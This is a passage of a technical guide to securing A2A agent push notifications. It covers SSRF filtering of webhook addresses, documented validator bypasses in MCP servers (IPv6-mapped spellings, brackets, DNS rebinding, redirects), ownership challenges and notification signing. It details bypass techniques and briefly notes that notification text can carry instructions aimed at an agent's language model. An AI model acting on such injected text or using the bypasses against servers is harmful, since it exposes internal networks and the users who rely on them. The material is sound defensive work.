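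The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, CVE-2026-14540, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. The program did not restrict redirects or check the IP address before calling it. In JPMorgan's software, one of two tools for fetching documents checked the address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address. The bank had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, and it introduced the flaw when it added a feature that did.

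Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all make the same mistake. The five cases support this prediction but don't show how common the mistake is, because Stanciuc doesn't say how many servers Mohiuddin examined. Google's case also has a public advisory, while the details of JPMorgan's come from Mohiuddin's account.

An MCP server typically makes the request during a tool call and can return what it fetched, so the attacker may be able to read internal data. An A2A server stores the address, sends a POST later and doesn't return the reply to the client. Because of these differences, the MCP cases don't show that A2A webhooks are vulnerable, but they are evidence that developers of agent servers forget to check addresses. A2A developers at least have a written recommendation to check, although they have to accept addresses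 from clients for webhooks to work.

Agent frameworks have had similar flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-25580* reports that Pydantic AI versions before 1.56.0 could download from internal addresses hidden in a message history. This flaw resembles the file links in A2A messages more than A2A's webhooks. NVIDIA recorded an SSRF flaw in the chat interface of its NeMo Agent Toolkit and fixed it in version 1.3.0.

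No confirmed case of SSRF or flooding through an A2A push notification appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence of safety, since companies seldom disclose attacks on their internal networks, and a delayed request whose reply nobody sees is easy to miss.

The nearest public case is IBM's *CVE-2026-77822* (2026), a flaw in ContextForge MCP Gateway, a program that connects agents and tools. In versions up to 1.0.8, a logged-in attacker could use DNS rebinding to exploit the function that calls other A2A agents and obtain sensitive information. DNS rebinding means changing the address behind a host name after the name has passed a check. IBM rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and advised operators who couldn't upgrade immediately to switch off A2A.

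## Checking a webhook address before and during delivery

Section 13.2 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that servers validate webhook addresses to prevent SSRF. It lists three measures:

- Reject addresses in four IPv4 ranges: 10.0.0.0/8, 127.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16.
- Reject localhost and link-local addresses.
- Use allowlists (lists of permitted destinations) where appropriate.

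The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address that begins with 10. Addresses that begin with 127 refer to the machine itself, and the other three ranges belong to private networks. Link-local addresses, which work only on the local network segment, include the cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254, so a server that follows the list blocks the best-known target.

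The 2025 page *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* has different advice:

| Measure | 2025 page | Section 13.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked IP ranges | None named | Four, plus localhost and link-local |
| Allowlist | If feasible | Where appropriate |
| Test request to prove ownership | Recommended | Absent |
| Firewall rules for outgoing requests | Suggested | Absent |
| HTTPS | Part of the field's definition | Recommended |

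Version 1.0 therefore gives developers a more precise filter, but it omits the two measures that can still help when an address gets past the filter.

### What the list leaves out

A server that blocks only the listed addresses remains open to several attacks:

| Missing from the list | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| 0.0.0.0/8 | On Linux, a connection to 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine itself |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Private networks such as Tailscale use this range, and so does Alibaba Cloud's metadata service |
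| fc00::/7 | This is IPv6's private range, and Amazon's metadata service has an optional address in it |
| IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 | They give a private machine a second spelling |
| Redirects | A permitted address can send the server to a forbidden one |
| DNS rebinding | A name can lead to a different machine after the check |

wycats (2026), in *Day 14*, a developer's account of building SSRF protection, blocks 13 IPv4 ranges. The specification's list covers five of them, counting link-local. wycats also blocks three IPv6 formats that contain an IPv4 address: mapped addresses, NAT64 and 6to4. Without these, wycats warns, the 13 IPv4 rules might as well not exist. That is true of mapped addresses, which work on most machines. NAT64 and 6to4 addresses are dangerous only if the network has a gateway or tunnel that forwards them.

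Accepting only public addresses is safer than trying to list every bad range. For example, OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, had a flaw in which its blocklist lacked four special IPv6 ranges (GCVE, 2026). All public IPv6 addresses currently come from 2000::/3, so a server can reject everything outside that block, along with the special ranges inside it, including 6to4. A server on an IPv6-only network may need NAT64 to reach ordinary IPv4 webhooks, in which case it should extract and check the IPv4 address.

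Some internal services, however, have public addresses. For example, virtual machines on Microsoft Azure reach a platform service at 168.63.129.16, so a check that blocks only private ranges would allow it. The operator has to add such addresses to the blocklist by hand.

### A complete check

The following procedure covers the gaps in the list:

```
check(target):
  require HTTPS, a permitted port and no user name or password
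  require a host name, not an IP address
  look up all A and AAAA records for the name
  reject if there are none, or if any address is not public
  return the addresses

registration:
  target = parse(url)
  refuse the config if check(target) fails
  store the parsed target with the config

every delivery attempt, including retries:
  addresses = check(target)
  connect to one of these addresses without another lookup
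  verify that the certificate matches the host name
  send the notification
  treat a redirect as a failed delivery
```

The server parses the address once because programs interpret unusual spellings differently. Some read `0177.0.0.1` as the public address 177.0.0.1, while others take the leading zero to mean octal and read it as 127.0.0.1. basemind, a program that supplies coding agents with context and supports A2A webhooks, rejects such spellings. According to a comment in its code, one address could otherwise pass the check while the HTTP library connected to another. Parsers also interpret addresses that contain user names differently, and a webhook doesn't need a user name in its address.

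Requiring a host name avoids most of these problems if the server recognizes IP addresses written as plain numbers. The string 2130706433 can pass for a host name, but many programs read it as 127.0.0.1 (127 × 2^24 + 1). No top-level domain consists only of digits, so a server can reject any host whose last part is a decimal or hexadecimal number.

HTTPS protects the notification from eavesdroppers and also makes SSRF harder. Before the server sends its POST, the machine at the other end has to present a certificate for the webhook's host name. If the competitor's domain resolves to the vetting firm's build system, the connection fails because that system has no certificate for the domain. HTTPS doesn't prevent SSRF if the server doesn't verify certificates, or if the competitor registers the build system's own host name and the system has a valid certificate for it. Even a failed connection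 can reveal through its timing that the machine exists, so the server still needs the address check.

Restricting the port, normally to 443, keeps clients from using the server to probe other services on a public machine. A client whose webhook uses another port needs an exception.

A domain name can have several A records, which hold IPv4 addresses, and several AAAA records, which hold IPv6 addresses. If the server checks only the first address, the HTTP library may connect to one that was never checked. The server must therefore check every address and reject the name if any of them is private.

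The server should return the same error for every refused webhook. If it distinguished "private address" from "unknown host", the competitor could register webhooks with guessed hostnames and learn which machines exist on the internal network. A DNS resolver limited to public names also prevents this, except for internal machines that the firm has listed in public DNS.

### Names that change their address

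Suppose the competitor registers `https://hook.rival.example` on Monday, when the hostname resolves to its own public server. The competitor controls the DNS records for its domain, so on Friday it can point the hostname at 10.0.0.8, a machine inside the vetting firm. A server that checked the hostname only on Monday will try to deliver Friday's notification to that machine.

Shopware's *Secure webhook target validation*, a July 2026 design record for an online-shop platform, makes a strong case for checking the address at delivery. Shopware requires a check before delivery to decide whether the server may send the request, because DNS records can change and some stored webhooks are older than the check. It also checks the address when someone enters it, but only to give the operator early feedback.

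Both reasons apply to A2A, where a config can remain active until the task ends. Checking at delivery also lets operators block another address range and have the new rule cover existing webhooks immediately.

A webhook's address can still change between a check just before delivery and the connection itself. The server looks up the name to check it, and the HTTP library may look it up again to connect. An attacker's DNS server can answer the first lookup with a public address and the second, milliseconds later, with a private one. Hollo, a social network server, had this flaw because of Fedify, a library it uses to communicate with other servers. Fedify checked that a name had only public addresses, then let the HTTP client look up the name again. The fix restricts connections to the addresses that passed the check.

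Shopware does the same through an option in the cURL library that fixes the IP address for a given host name and port, which is called pinning. The program still verifies the certificate against the host name, so pinning doesn't weaken HTTPS.

Shopware acknowledges that pinning doesn't close the gap if the HTTP software doesn't support it, and that pinning to one address prevents the server from switching to another during the same attempt. A retry can use a different address. If the server uses an HTTP proxy, the proxy usually looks up the name itself, so the pin has no effect and the proxy has to do the checking. Some libraries instead let the program inspect the actual IP address as the connection opens and close the connection before sending anything.

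### Refusing or rechecking redirects

Shopware's HTTP library follows redirects by default, so checking only the registered address wouldn't have been enough. Shopware considered refusing all redirects but decided against it because existing customers may rely on them, for instance after moving a webhook. Its design instead turns off automatic redirects, then checks and pins each new address before sending the next request. It also limits the number of redirects and keeps the request method as POST.

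Each address in a redirect chain needs to be checked before it is requested. Codeep's *v3.3.3* (2026), the release notes of a coding agent, describes a function that checked redirects only at the end of the chain, after it had requested every address along the way. Another function didn't check redirects at all, so a public web page could send the agent to services on the user's own machine. Codeep now checks each address before requesting it and allows 30 seconds for the whole chain. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41297 (GCVE-0-2026-41297)* (2026) also records unchecked redirects in the OpenClaw function that downloads plugins.

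It is better for a new A2A server to refuse redirects. The specification requires a webhook to acknowledge a notification with a success code, and a redirect is not a success code. A client that moves its webhook can register the new address. A server that follows redirects must also avoid sending the webhook's secrets to any other host.

### Validators that failed

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, a package that fetches web pages for AI models. The flaw affects versions from 1.1.0 up to the fix in 1.2.0, and OffSeq reports no known attacks. The flaw's severity rating is 9.2 out of 10 because an attacker needs no login and can read confidential data. The same mistake in an A2A webhook sender would probably do less harm, because the client normally has to log in and doesn't see the reply.

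The flaw lies in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`. Their names suggest that the package checked both the address as written and the IP address behind it, which is more than many servers do. It isn't clear from the names which input got past the checks.

The package had failed in this way before. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions <1.1.0* (2025) covers the earlier flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-65513* (2025) describes as a bypass of private IP validation. The new flaw begins with version 1.1.0, the first version outside the range Snyk gives for the old one, so repairing or replacing a validator evidently doesn't guarantee that it works.

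Flaws in two similar packages show in detail how such checks can fail:

- GitLab's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes a failure in auth-fetch-mcp 3.0.1. An attacker can write 127.0.0.1 as the mapped IPv6 address `::ffff:127.0.0.1`. The URL parser rewrites this as `::ffff:7f00:1`, which is the same address in hexadecimal. The validator looked for an ordinary IPv4 address at the end, didn't recognize `7f00:1` as one and let the request through.
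- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) describes a failure in mcp-fetch. URLs put IPv6 addresses in square brackets, and the validator forgot to remove them. It therefore didn't recognize the text as an IP address and skipped the private-range check. It then tried to look up the bracketed text as a name, found no addresses and reported the target as safe. The HTTP client removed the brackets and connected.

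Codeep had the same problem with mapped addresses and now classifies addresses by their bytes, not by how they are written. The second failure shows that a server must reject a name that has no addresses, because a loop that looks for private addresses in an empty list will find none and let the name through.

Developers should test these cases by running each spelling of a forbidden address through the entire delivery program and checking whether it opens a connection. Testing only the validator can miss cases where the HTTP library interprets an address differently.

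### Network controls

A firewall that restricts outgoing traffic checks the IP address the server connects to. By then the software has parsed the URL, looked up names and followed any redirects, so an unusual spelling can't disguise the destination.

The vetting firm could run webhook delivery as a separate program on its own network segment. The program would receive notifications from a queue and could reach only that queue, a DNS resolver and the public internet. If the validator approved 10.0.0.8 by mistake, the firewall would block the connection. The program should also run without cloud permissions, so that a successful request to a metadata service yields no useful credentials.

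Firewalls also need testing. On Amazon's cloud, the standard network filters don't apply to traffic between a virtual machine and its metadata service, so the operator has to disable that service or block it on the machine itself. Rules written only for IPv4 may leave IPv6 traffic unfiltered.

Another option is to send all notifications through a filtering proxy, which applies the same address rules to every program in the company. The proxy helps only if the firewall prevents programs from bypassing it. wycats uses such a proxy for a web browser that the server controls, because a browser opens many connections that the surrounding program can't check one by one.

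The firm should keep the address check even if it has a firewall. The check can refuse a bad address at registration, while a firewall only makes the connection fail later. Companies also change their networks, and the existing firewall rules may not protect a new internal service.

### Three addresses

Suppose the competitor tries three webhooks on a server that uses the complete check and has a firewall:

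| Webhook | At registration | At delivery |
|---|---|---|
| `https://build.vetting.example/start`, an internal build system | Rejected, because the name has a private address | Never reached |
| `https://hook.rival.example`, public on Monday and private on Friday | Accepted | Rejected on Friday |
| `https://charity.example/contact`, an unrelated charity's contact form | Accepted | Delivered |

If the second name changed between the check and the connection, the server would still connect to the public address it had checked. The third webhook passes every test because it has a valid certificate, a permitted port and a public address that never changes. The firewall also allows it. Filtering can confirm that an address is outside the vetting firm's network, but it can't confirm that the address's owner wants the notifications.

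Lotfi and colleagues list this weakness as "Unverified Webhook URL" among their 11 findings and refer to section 13.2. They assume that servers follow every recommendation, including the one to prevent SSRF, so the finding probably concerns public addresses like the charity's. They classify it as a threat to availability and confidentiality. The flood of requests described earlier would threaten availability. Confidentiality can be lost even without an attacker, because the vetting agent may send the Halden report and the webhook's secret to a stranger if the manufacturer mistypes its webhook address.

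An allowlist can solve the problem if the vetting firm knows its customers. When the manufacturer signs up, the firm records that its webhooks belong at `buyer.example` and accepts no others from that account. Each customer needs a separate list, because with a shared one the competitor could direct its notifications to the manufacturer. If a customer uses a hosting provider's shared domain, its entry should not cover the whole domain, because that would also allow webhooks belonging to everyone else who rents space there.

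### Asking the address to confirm

A server that accepts unknown clients needs a different method, such as sending a challenge to the webhook and waiting for the right answer before it sends any notifications. The test request that the 2025 page recommends carries a unique `validationToken`, which the webhook could return to prove ownership. According to that page, A2A's Python samples demonstrate a simple form of this exchange. Version 1.0 does not define one.

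Two existing standards show how it could work. WebSub, a W3C standard for subscribing to updates from websites, uses these steps:

1. The subscriber asks a distribution server, called a hub, to send updates on a topic to a webhook.
2. The hub sends a GET request to the webhook with the topic and a random string.
3. The webhook checks that it really wants this subscription. If so, it returns a success code with the random string as the body of its reply.
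4. The hub starts sending updates. The subscription expires after a set time, and the hub repeats the challenge when the subscriber renews it.

The charity's contact form would fail at the third step, because it wouldn't return the random string on its own. The hub has to require that the response match the string exactly. If it accepted any page that contained the string, a search page that repeats visitors' queries would pass.

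The webhook specification of CloudEvents, a common format for describing events, uses an OPTIONS request that names the sender. The webhook permits the sender in a reply header and can also set a maximum number of requests per minute. The limit helps against floods, but the permission applies to all of the sender's requests. If the manufacturer has allowed the vetting firm to call its webhook, the competitor can register the same webhook with the firm for the competitor's own tasks, and the check will pass. WebSub prevents this by including the topic in its check, as long as the webhook compares the topic with the subscriptions it expects.

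An A2A challenge would therefore need to identify the particular registration. The Task ID isn't always suitable, because a client that attaches a webhook to its first message doesn't yet know the ID. The server could instead include a hash of the `token` the client chose for the config. The client can compute the same hash to recognize its registration. If the token is long and random, a stranger who receives the challenge at a mistyped address can't work out the token from the hash.

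In the flood described earlier, challenging each of the competitor's 20 configs would cut the requests to the charity from as many as 4,000 to 20. The server can reduce the number further by remembering failed challenges and limiting how often it contacts the same host.

Challenges still have weaknesses:

- The challenge is itself a request to a client-supplied address, so the server must run the complete check first. Otherwise the ownership check becomes another route for SSRF.
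- An attacker's webhook can answer the challenge and later redirect notifications to the victim. The server must refuse redirects or send a new challenge to the new address.
- A domain can change hands. The server should repeat the challenge from time to time, especially for tasks that last weeks.
- A successful answer doesn't show that the client may receive the task's results, so the server still needs the owner check.

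A challenge adds little work for either side, usually one extra request per webhook. Compatibility is a larger problem because a client that follows version 1.0 doesn't have to answer challenges, so a server that required them would refuse some legitimate webhooks. Challenges could start as an A2A extension, which a server can declare in its Agent Card. A company could also prove control of its domain once by publishing a code in its DNS records. This works with existing webhook software, but it requires manual setup and doesn't suit clients that don't control a domain.

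For webhooks that can't answer a challenge, the server can limit the damage by counting failures per destination instead of per config. If it stops after five consecutive failures across all tasks, a website that rejects the notifications receives about five requests instead of thousands. But some websites return a success code for any POST, so the server must also cap the total number of notifications it sends to an unconfirmed address.

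## Authenticating notifications and rejecting forged ones

A client's webhook has to accept requests from the internet, so anyone who learns its address can send one. Suppose the manufacturer's competitor finds the purchasing agent's webhook address and the Halden Task ID in a leaked log. On Tuesday evening, while the vetting agent is still searching registers, the competitor posts a forged notification. Its body contains a whole task in the completed state, including a report describing Halden Metals as solvent and free of sanctions. If the purchasing agent trusts the body, it places the order. The vetting firm can't notice the attack, because the competitor never contacted its server.

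False notifications about other states can also do harm:

- After a false "failed", the purchasing agent may order and pay for a second check.
- A false "auth required" can ask a manager to approve the purchase of a credit report through a link. A2A expects such approvals to happen outside the protocol, so the link looks normal, but the page behind it can collect the manager's password.
- The text in any notification can contain instructions aimed at the language model behind the purchasing agent.

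The competitor could also replay a genuine notification it has captured, including its valid credentials. If it resends Tuesday's question after the purchasing agent has answered, the agent may answer again, perhaps differently.

### What the client must check

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the client's duties in two places, and the lists disagree:

| Duty | Section 4.3.3 | Section 13.2 |
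|---|---|---|
| Verify who sent the notification | SHOULD | MUST |
| Check that the Task ID matches an expected task | MUST | SHOULD |
| Acknowledge receipt with a success code | MUST | MUST |
| Handle duplicates without repeating their effect | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Limit the rate of incoming notifications | Absent | SHOULD |
| Use an HTTPS address for the webhook | Absent | SHOULD |

A client that skips either of the first two checks violates one of the sections, so the safe reading is that both are mandatory. Neither check can replace the other. A correct Task ID doesn't show who sent the notification, because Task IDs aren't secret. Knowing the sender isn't enough either, because the competitor can register the manufacturer's webhook for one of its own tasks, and the manufacturer will then receive genuine notifications about the wrong task.

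A larger gap is that the `authentication` field is optional. The server must send the credentials specified in the config, and the client must verify notifications with them. If a config contains only an address, there are no credentials to send or verify, so both sides conform even though the client can't tell a forged notification from a genuine one. A config can also name a scheme, such as Bearer, without any credentials. The client, which has the most to lose from this gap, can close it by always supplying a secret.

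The requirement to return a success code applies only to notifications the client has successfully received, so a client can answer a forged one with an authentication error (401) and still conform to the protocol.

### What each method proves

The documentation describes several ways for a server to authenticate itself to a webhook. They differ in what they prove about the sender, the content and the freshness of a notification:

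| Method | Sender | Content | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification token | Someone who knows the string | Nothing | Nothing |
| Static Bearer credential | Someone who knows the secret | Nothing | Nothing |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) over the body | Someone who has the shared key | The body is unchanged | Nothing, unless the hash also covers a time and an identifier |
| Signed JSON Web Token (JWT) with published keys | Whoever holds the server's private key | The body is unchanged, but only if the token includes its hash | The notification is recent and new, if the client checks the token's time and identifier |
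| Mutual TLS | Whoever holds the private key for the server's certificate | Nobody changed the body on the way to the end of the encrypted connection | Nobody on the network resent it, but a program behind the connection could have |

A notification token and a static Bearer credential are equally strong, because each is a fixed string that the server repeats in every notification. Ghumare's example config contains both, but this adds little security because the two strings are stored in the same record and sent in the same request, so a leak of one probably exposes the other. Any proxy, log or notification service that captures even one request can reveal the secret. Whoever obtains it can forge notifications until the client stops accepting it.

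With an HMAC, the server doesn't send the secret. It combines the secret key with the message to compute a short value, called a tag, and the client repeats the calculation and compares the results. To prove freshness too, the calculation has to include the time and an identifier:

```
tag = HMAC-SHA256(key, time + "." + identifier + "." + body)
```

An observer who captures this notification can resend it but can't write a new one. *TulaFale*, a 2004 paper on a tool for analysing web service protocols, explains why the protected data must include the time. Otherwise, an attacker can record a message, wait until the receiver has forgotten its identifier, insert a current time and resend it.

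The manufacturer can't use an HMAC tag to prove to a court what the vetting firm sent, because both have the key and the manufacturer could have computed the tag itself. A signature made with the firm's private key avoids this problem, because only the firm can produce it.

In the usual HTTPS handshake, only the receiving side presents a certificate. Mutual TLS requires the vetting server to present one too. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which proposes a reference model for organisations that use agents, warns that encrypting a channel does not prevent replay and recommends single-use tokens with a short expiry. Ordinary TLS does stop an outsider from replaying recorded traffic on a new connection, but the encryption often ends at a proxy or a shared notification service, and anything behind that point can store a notification and deliver it again.

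### The signed-token flow

*Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*, the 2025 documentation page, works through only one method in detail. A JSON Web Token (JWT) consists of a header, a set of statements called claims, and a signature over both. For the final notification in the supplier check, it might contain:

```
header: { "alg": "ES256", "kid": "vetting-key-7" }

claims: { "iss": "https://vetting.example",
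          "aud": "https://buyer.example/hooks/vetting",
          "iat": 1796810400,
          "exp": 1796810700,
          "jti": "4e0c7a52-91bd-4f0e-8a63-d2c5b7e9f014",
          "taskId": "task-b91e" }
```

The claims name the issuer (`iss`), the intended recipient or audience (`aud`), the time of issue (`iat`), the expiry time (`exp`), the token's own identifier (`jti`) and the task. Times are in seconds since 1970, so this token is valid for five minutes. The flow in *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* has these steps:

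1. The vetting server signs the token with its private key and sends it in the Authorization header as a Bearer token.
2. The client reads the key's name (`kid`) from the token's header.
3. It looks up the public key with that name in a list that the vetting server publishes, called a JSON Web Key Set (JWKS). It can keep a copy of the list so that it doesn't have to fetch it every time.
4. It verifies the signature with that key.
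5. It checks the issuer, audience, times and identifier.
6. If the config included a notification token, the client checks that too.

The competitor receives genuine signed notifications about its own tasks and could forward one to the manufacturer's webhook. The signature would be valid, but the manufacturer's client would reject the notification at the audience check because its audience is the competitor's webhook.

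The flow leaves out a hash of the body, so the signature proves that the vetting server issued a token for the Halden task, but not that the server wrote the accompanying report. HTTPS protects the body in transit, but a compromised notification service could keep the valid token and replace the report.

In *Secure Webhook Token (SWT)*, Knauer (2026) proposes a token format that includes a hash of any non-empty body. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet standards process. It was due to expire on 15 November 2026, so developers should treat it as a design to borrow from. It also has a gap, because its required claims don't include an audience. That is acceptable if every recipient has a separate shared key, but not if the server signs all its notifications with one private key. A sender can combine the two designs by adding Knauer's hash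 to the claims from the 2025 page. The client should compute the hash from the bytes it received, since parsing the JSON and writing it out again can change spaces or the order of fields.

Two mistakes can make the signature worthless:

- The client accepts a key list from an address that the token supplies. An attacker can then publish its own key and sign with it, and the lookup also gives it a way to make the client send requests to internal machines. The client should store the address of the key list when it first sets up the relationship with the vetting firm. For example, *harn-vm 0.8.7*, a Rust package with a receiver for A2A notifications, has settings for the key list's address and for the expected issuer and audience.
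- The client lets the token choose the signature algorithm. JWTs have an algorithm called "none", which means no signature at all. Some libraries could also be tricked into using a public key, which everyone knows, as the secret key for an HMAC. Knauer requires clients to compare the algorithm with a list of permitted ones before verifying anything, and to refuse "none".

Services outside A2A already authenticate notifications with signed tokens. Google Cloud's *Authentication for push subscriptions* describes how Pub/Sub, a message delivery service, does this. The document's sample receiver also reads a shared token from the URL, but a header is a better place for it because access logs may record the URL.

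### Can version 1.0 express signed tokens?

In version 1.0, the server copies the client's scheme and credentials into the Authorization header. This works for a fixed secret but not for a signed token, which the client can't supply because only the server can sign it, and the server has to create a new one for every notification.

*Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, a copy of the documentation page updated for version 1.0, still includes the signed-token flow. In its first step, the client chooses the Bearer scheme and may also name the issuer or audience it expects, but the version 1.0 config has no field for either.

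A client could choose Bearer and leave the credentials empty, which the server could read as a request to supply its own signed token. The specification permits such a config but doesn't give it this meaning, so another server might send the word "Bearer" with nothing after it. If the client did supply credentials, a server that replaced them with its own token would break the rule that it MUST send the credentials specified in the config. A Ruby library documented in *push notifications* generates its own signed token, which includes a hash of the body, and doesn't use the credentials value from the config.

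The other methods that the same documentation lists as common choices, API keys, HMAC signatures and mutual TLS, don't fit well either. The config has no field for the name of an API key's header or for a certificate. If a client put an HMAC key in the `credentials` field, the server would probably send the key itself with every notification. As Svix's *How A2A push notifications work* points out, version 1.0 has no signature scheme, so server developers have to design their own and clients have to support each design.

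An A2A extension could fix this without changing the specification. The Agent Card can list extensions with parameters, and these parameters could include the issuer, the address of the key list, the permitted algorithms and the name of a separate header for the signature. The server would still send the client's fixed secret in the Authorization header, so clients that don't support the extension would keep working.

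Without such an agreement, a client can rely only on a fixed secret. It should generate a long random secret for each config and use an HTTPS address. Section 13.2 recommends both measures, and HTTPS is essential because anyone who reads an unencrypted notification learns the secret. A fixed secret doesn't show whether a notification is new, so the client has to handle replays by other means.

### A procedure for the client

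The following procedure works with a fixed secret or a signed token:

```
registration:
  create a long random label
  webhook = https://buyer.example/hooks/{label}
  store the label with the expected credential and,
    once known, the Task ID

notification at /hooks/{label}:
  find the registration with this label; if none, return 401

  fixed secret: compare it in constant time
  signed token:
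    check the algorithm, signature, issuer and audience
    require now - 300 s <= issue time <= now + 60 s
    require that the token has not expired
    compare the signed hash with the hash of the raw body
  if any check fails, return 401

  if the Task ID is not known yet:
    save the notification for later and return 200
  if the Task ID differs from the registered one, return 403

  in one database transaction:
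    if this token identifier is already on record, return 200
    if GetTask has confirmed that the task is over, return 200
    record the identifier and put the update in a queue
  return 200

worker:
  process each queued update once
```

A notification doesn't carry its config's ID, so a client with several configs on one task needs the label in the webhook address to tell which config the notification belongs to and which secret to expect. The label can't replace the secret, because web addresses end up in logs.

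An ordinary string comparison stops at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the guess's opening characters are correct. An attacker who could measure this precisely could find a secret of 64 hexadecimal digits in at most 1,024 guesses (64 digits × 16 possible values), although each guess would need many repetitions to distinguish the timing difference from network delays. A constant-time comparison takes the same time for every guess. Most programming languages have a function for it, so there is little reason not to use one. Ghumare also recommends it, but the example in A2AKit's *push notifications* page compares the token with an ordinary inequality test.

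The time limits come from *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a design for another protocol for communication between agents. It accepts messages dated up to 300 seconds in the past or 60 seconds in the future, to allow for slow networks and inaccurate clocks. Within that window, it rejects any repeated pair of sender and identifier. A client that uses these limits has to remember each identifier for at least 360 seconds, because a token dated 60 seconds ahead stays acceptable for that long. At ten notifications a second, the client has to store about 3,600 identifiers.

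If the store of identifiers is full, *Agent Transfer Protocol* has the receiver return a temporary error instead of accepting an unchecked message. This also suits A2A, since a server that retries will deliver the notification later. When an identifier repeats, *Agent Transfer Protocol* also returns an error, but an A2A client should return a success code. The server may have resent an identical request because it never received the client's first acknowledgement, and an error would cause more retries.

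A client that attaches the config to its first message may receive a notification before it knows the Task ID, because the task may change before the reply arrives. If the client rejected the notification as unexpected, it could lose it, so in this procedure the client saves the notification and finishes the checks when the reply arrives.

A task can't leave a terminal state, so a "working" update that arrives after "completed" must be late or false, and the client can ignore it. But if the client had accepted a forged "completed", it would ignore every genuine update that followed. The procedure therefore treats a task as finished only after GetTask has confirmed it.

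The client should save an update before acknowledging it. If the client crashes after saving but before replying, the server may send a duplicate, which does no harm. If it replied first and then crashed before saving, the update would be lost. Actions outside the client's database need similar protection. For instance, the purchasing agent can use the Task ID as the order's reference, so that the ordering system refuses a second order with the same reference.

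These checks must also apply to requests that seem to come from inside the company. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found ten advisories about webhook authentication in OpenClaw's connections to services such as Slack, Discord and Twilio. OpenClaw had accepted requests without verifying their signatures, often because it exempted local addresses or proxies. Proxies also forward requests from the internet, so the exemption effectively disabled the check in real deployments. The fixes made verification unconditional. The analysis attributes the repeated mistake to the connections having been written separately, and recommends a shared verification interface with tests that every connection must pass.

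### Late and duplicate notifications

A token that expires after five minutes can cause retries to fail. If the manufacturer's webhook is down for half an hour and the server keeps resending the original token, the client will reject it as too old when the webhook comes back up. The server therefore has to sign a new token for each attempt. Knauer requires a new identifier for every retry and recommends that tokens normally last no longer than 15 minutes.

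If each retry gets a new identifier, however, the client can't use identifiers to recognize two deliveries of the same event. The client will reject an attacker's replay because its identifier is old, but it will accept a legitimate retry as a new notification. It needs another way to recognize duplicates, but A2A events have no identifier of their own.

Svix suggests using the Task ID and the change of state to detect duplicates. This works for "completed", which a task can reach only once, but it can fail for questions. If the vetting agent asks which company to check and later asks whether to include subsidiaries, the task enters the input-required state twice, and a client that treats the second notification as a duplicate will miss the second question. Comparing the status timestamp or the ID of the question's message would distinguish the two notifications, although a status update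 doesn't have to include either. Section 4.3.3 of version 1.0 briefly covers retries and duplicates, although Svix states that the version covers neither.

Reports that arrive in pieces are harder to handle because the pieces have no numbers. An artifact update can be marked as content to append or as the last piece, but the client may still repeat a paragraph if a piece arrives twice, or put paragraphs in the wrong order if one arrives late. If a piece never arrives, the client may not notice. In the supplier check, the missing piece could be the one that reports a sanction. Lotfi and colleagues list an "Artifact Chunk Integrity Gap" among their 11 findings but don't describe an attack.

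### Changing secrets and keys

The specification recommends rotating notification secrets periodically. A separate secret for each config limits the need for this, because the client can stop accepting the secret when a two-day task ends. For a task that lasts months, or after a leak, the client has to replace it. A2A has no operation for updating a config, so the client proceeds as follows:

1. It creates a second config with a new label and a new secret.
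2. It accepts notifications under both, which means that most updates arrive twice.
3. It deletes the old config.
4. It continues to accept the old secret for a short time, in case a delivery is still on its way.

If the client deletes the old config before creating the new one, it could miss an update in between. After a leak, it may prefer that risk, and it can call GetTask to find out what it missed.

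With signed tokens, the server manages the key change. It publishes the new public key, gives clients time to refresh their copies of the key list, and then starts signing with the new private key. It keeps the old public key in the list until every token signed with the old private key has expired. If the old private key is stolen, the server has to remove the old public key at once, but clients will still trust that key, and may accept forgeries, until they refresh their copies.

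A client that encounters an unknown key name should fetch the list again, because the server may have just added a key. It also has to limit how often it does this, because an attacker could otherwise send tokens with invented key names and make the client request the list thousands of times.

### Using a notification only as a prompt

The purchasing agent can avoid most of these problems by not trusting the notification's body. When a notification arrives, the agent notes that the Halden task may have changed, calls GetTask over its own authenticated connection to the vetting server, and acts only on the reply. Both versions of the documentation describe a GetTask call as the typical next step after a client verifies a notification.

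The client must take the address for the GetTask call from its own records, not from the notification. HTTPS then confirms that the reply comes from the vetting server, and the client's usual credentials give it access to the task. If the competitor sends a false "completed", the purchasing agent calls GetTask, sees that the task is still working and continues to wait. The false request for approval fails as long as the client shows the manager only text it has fetched from the vetting server.

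Fetching also handles replays, late updates and missing pieces, because GetTask returns the task's current state and stored artifacts. The vetting server can leave the report out of its notifications, so a leaked notification reveals less.

The cost in requests is small. In the supplier check, the client makes two additional calls, one for the question and one for the result. Other costs need some planning:

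- The client needs valid credentials when the notification arrives. If its access token expired during the two days, it has to obtain a new one first.
- The vetting server has to be available. If it isn't, the client must keep the prompt and try again.
- The client may miss passing messages. The specification doesn't guarantee that the task's history contains every message, so a progress note in a notification may not appear in the reply to GetTask. Since the specification also bars clients from relying on messages for critical information, this seldom matters.
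- An attacker can use false notifications to make the client call the vetting server. If the client fetches each task at most once every 30 seconds, even 1,000 false notifications a minute about the Halden task cause only two calls. It should make a final call at the end of each interval so that it doesn't overlook a real change.

Authentication is still worthwhile because it lets the client discard most false notifications before they cause further work, and section 13.2 requires it anyway. Neither authentication nor fetching helps if a notification never arrives, so the client still has to poll occasionally.

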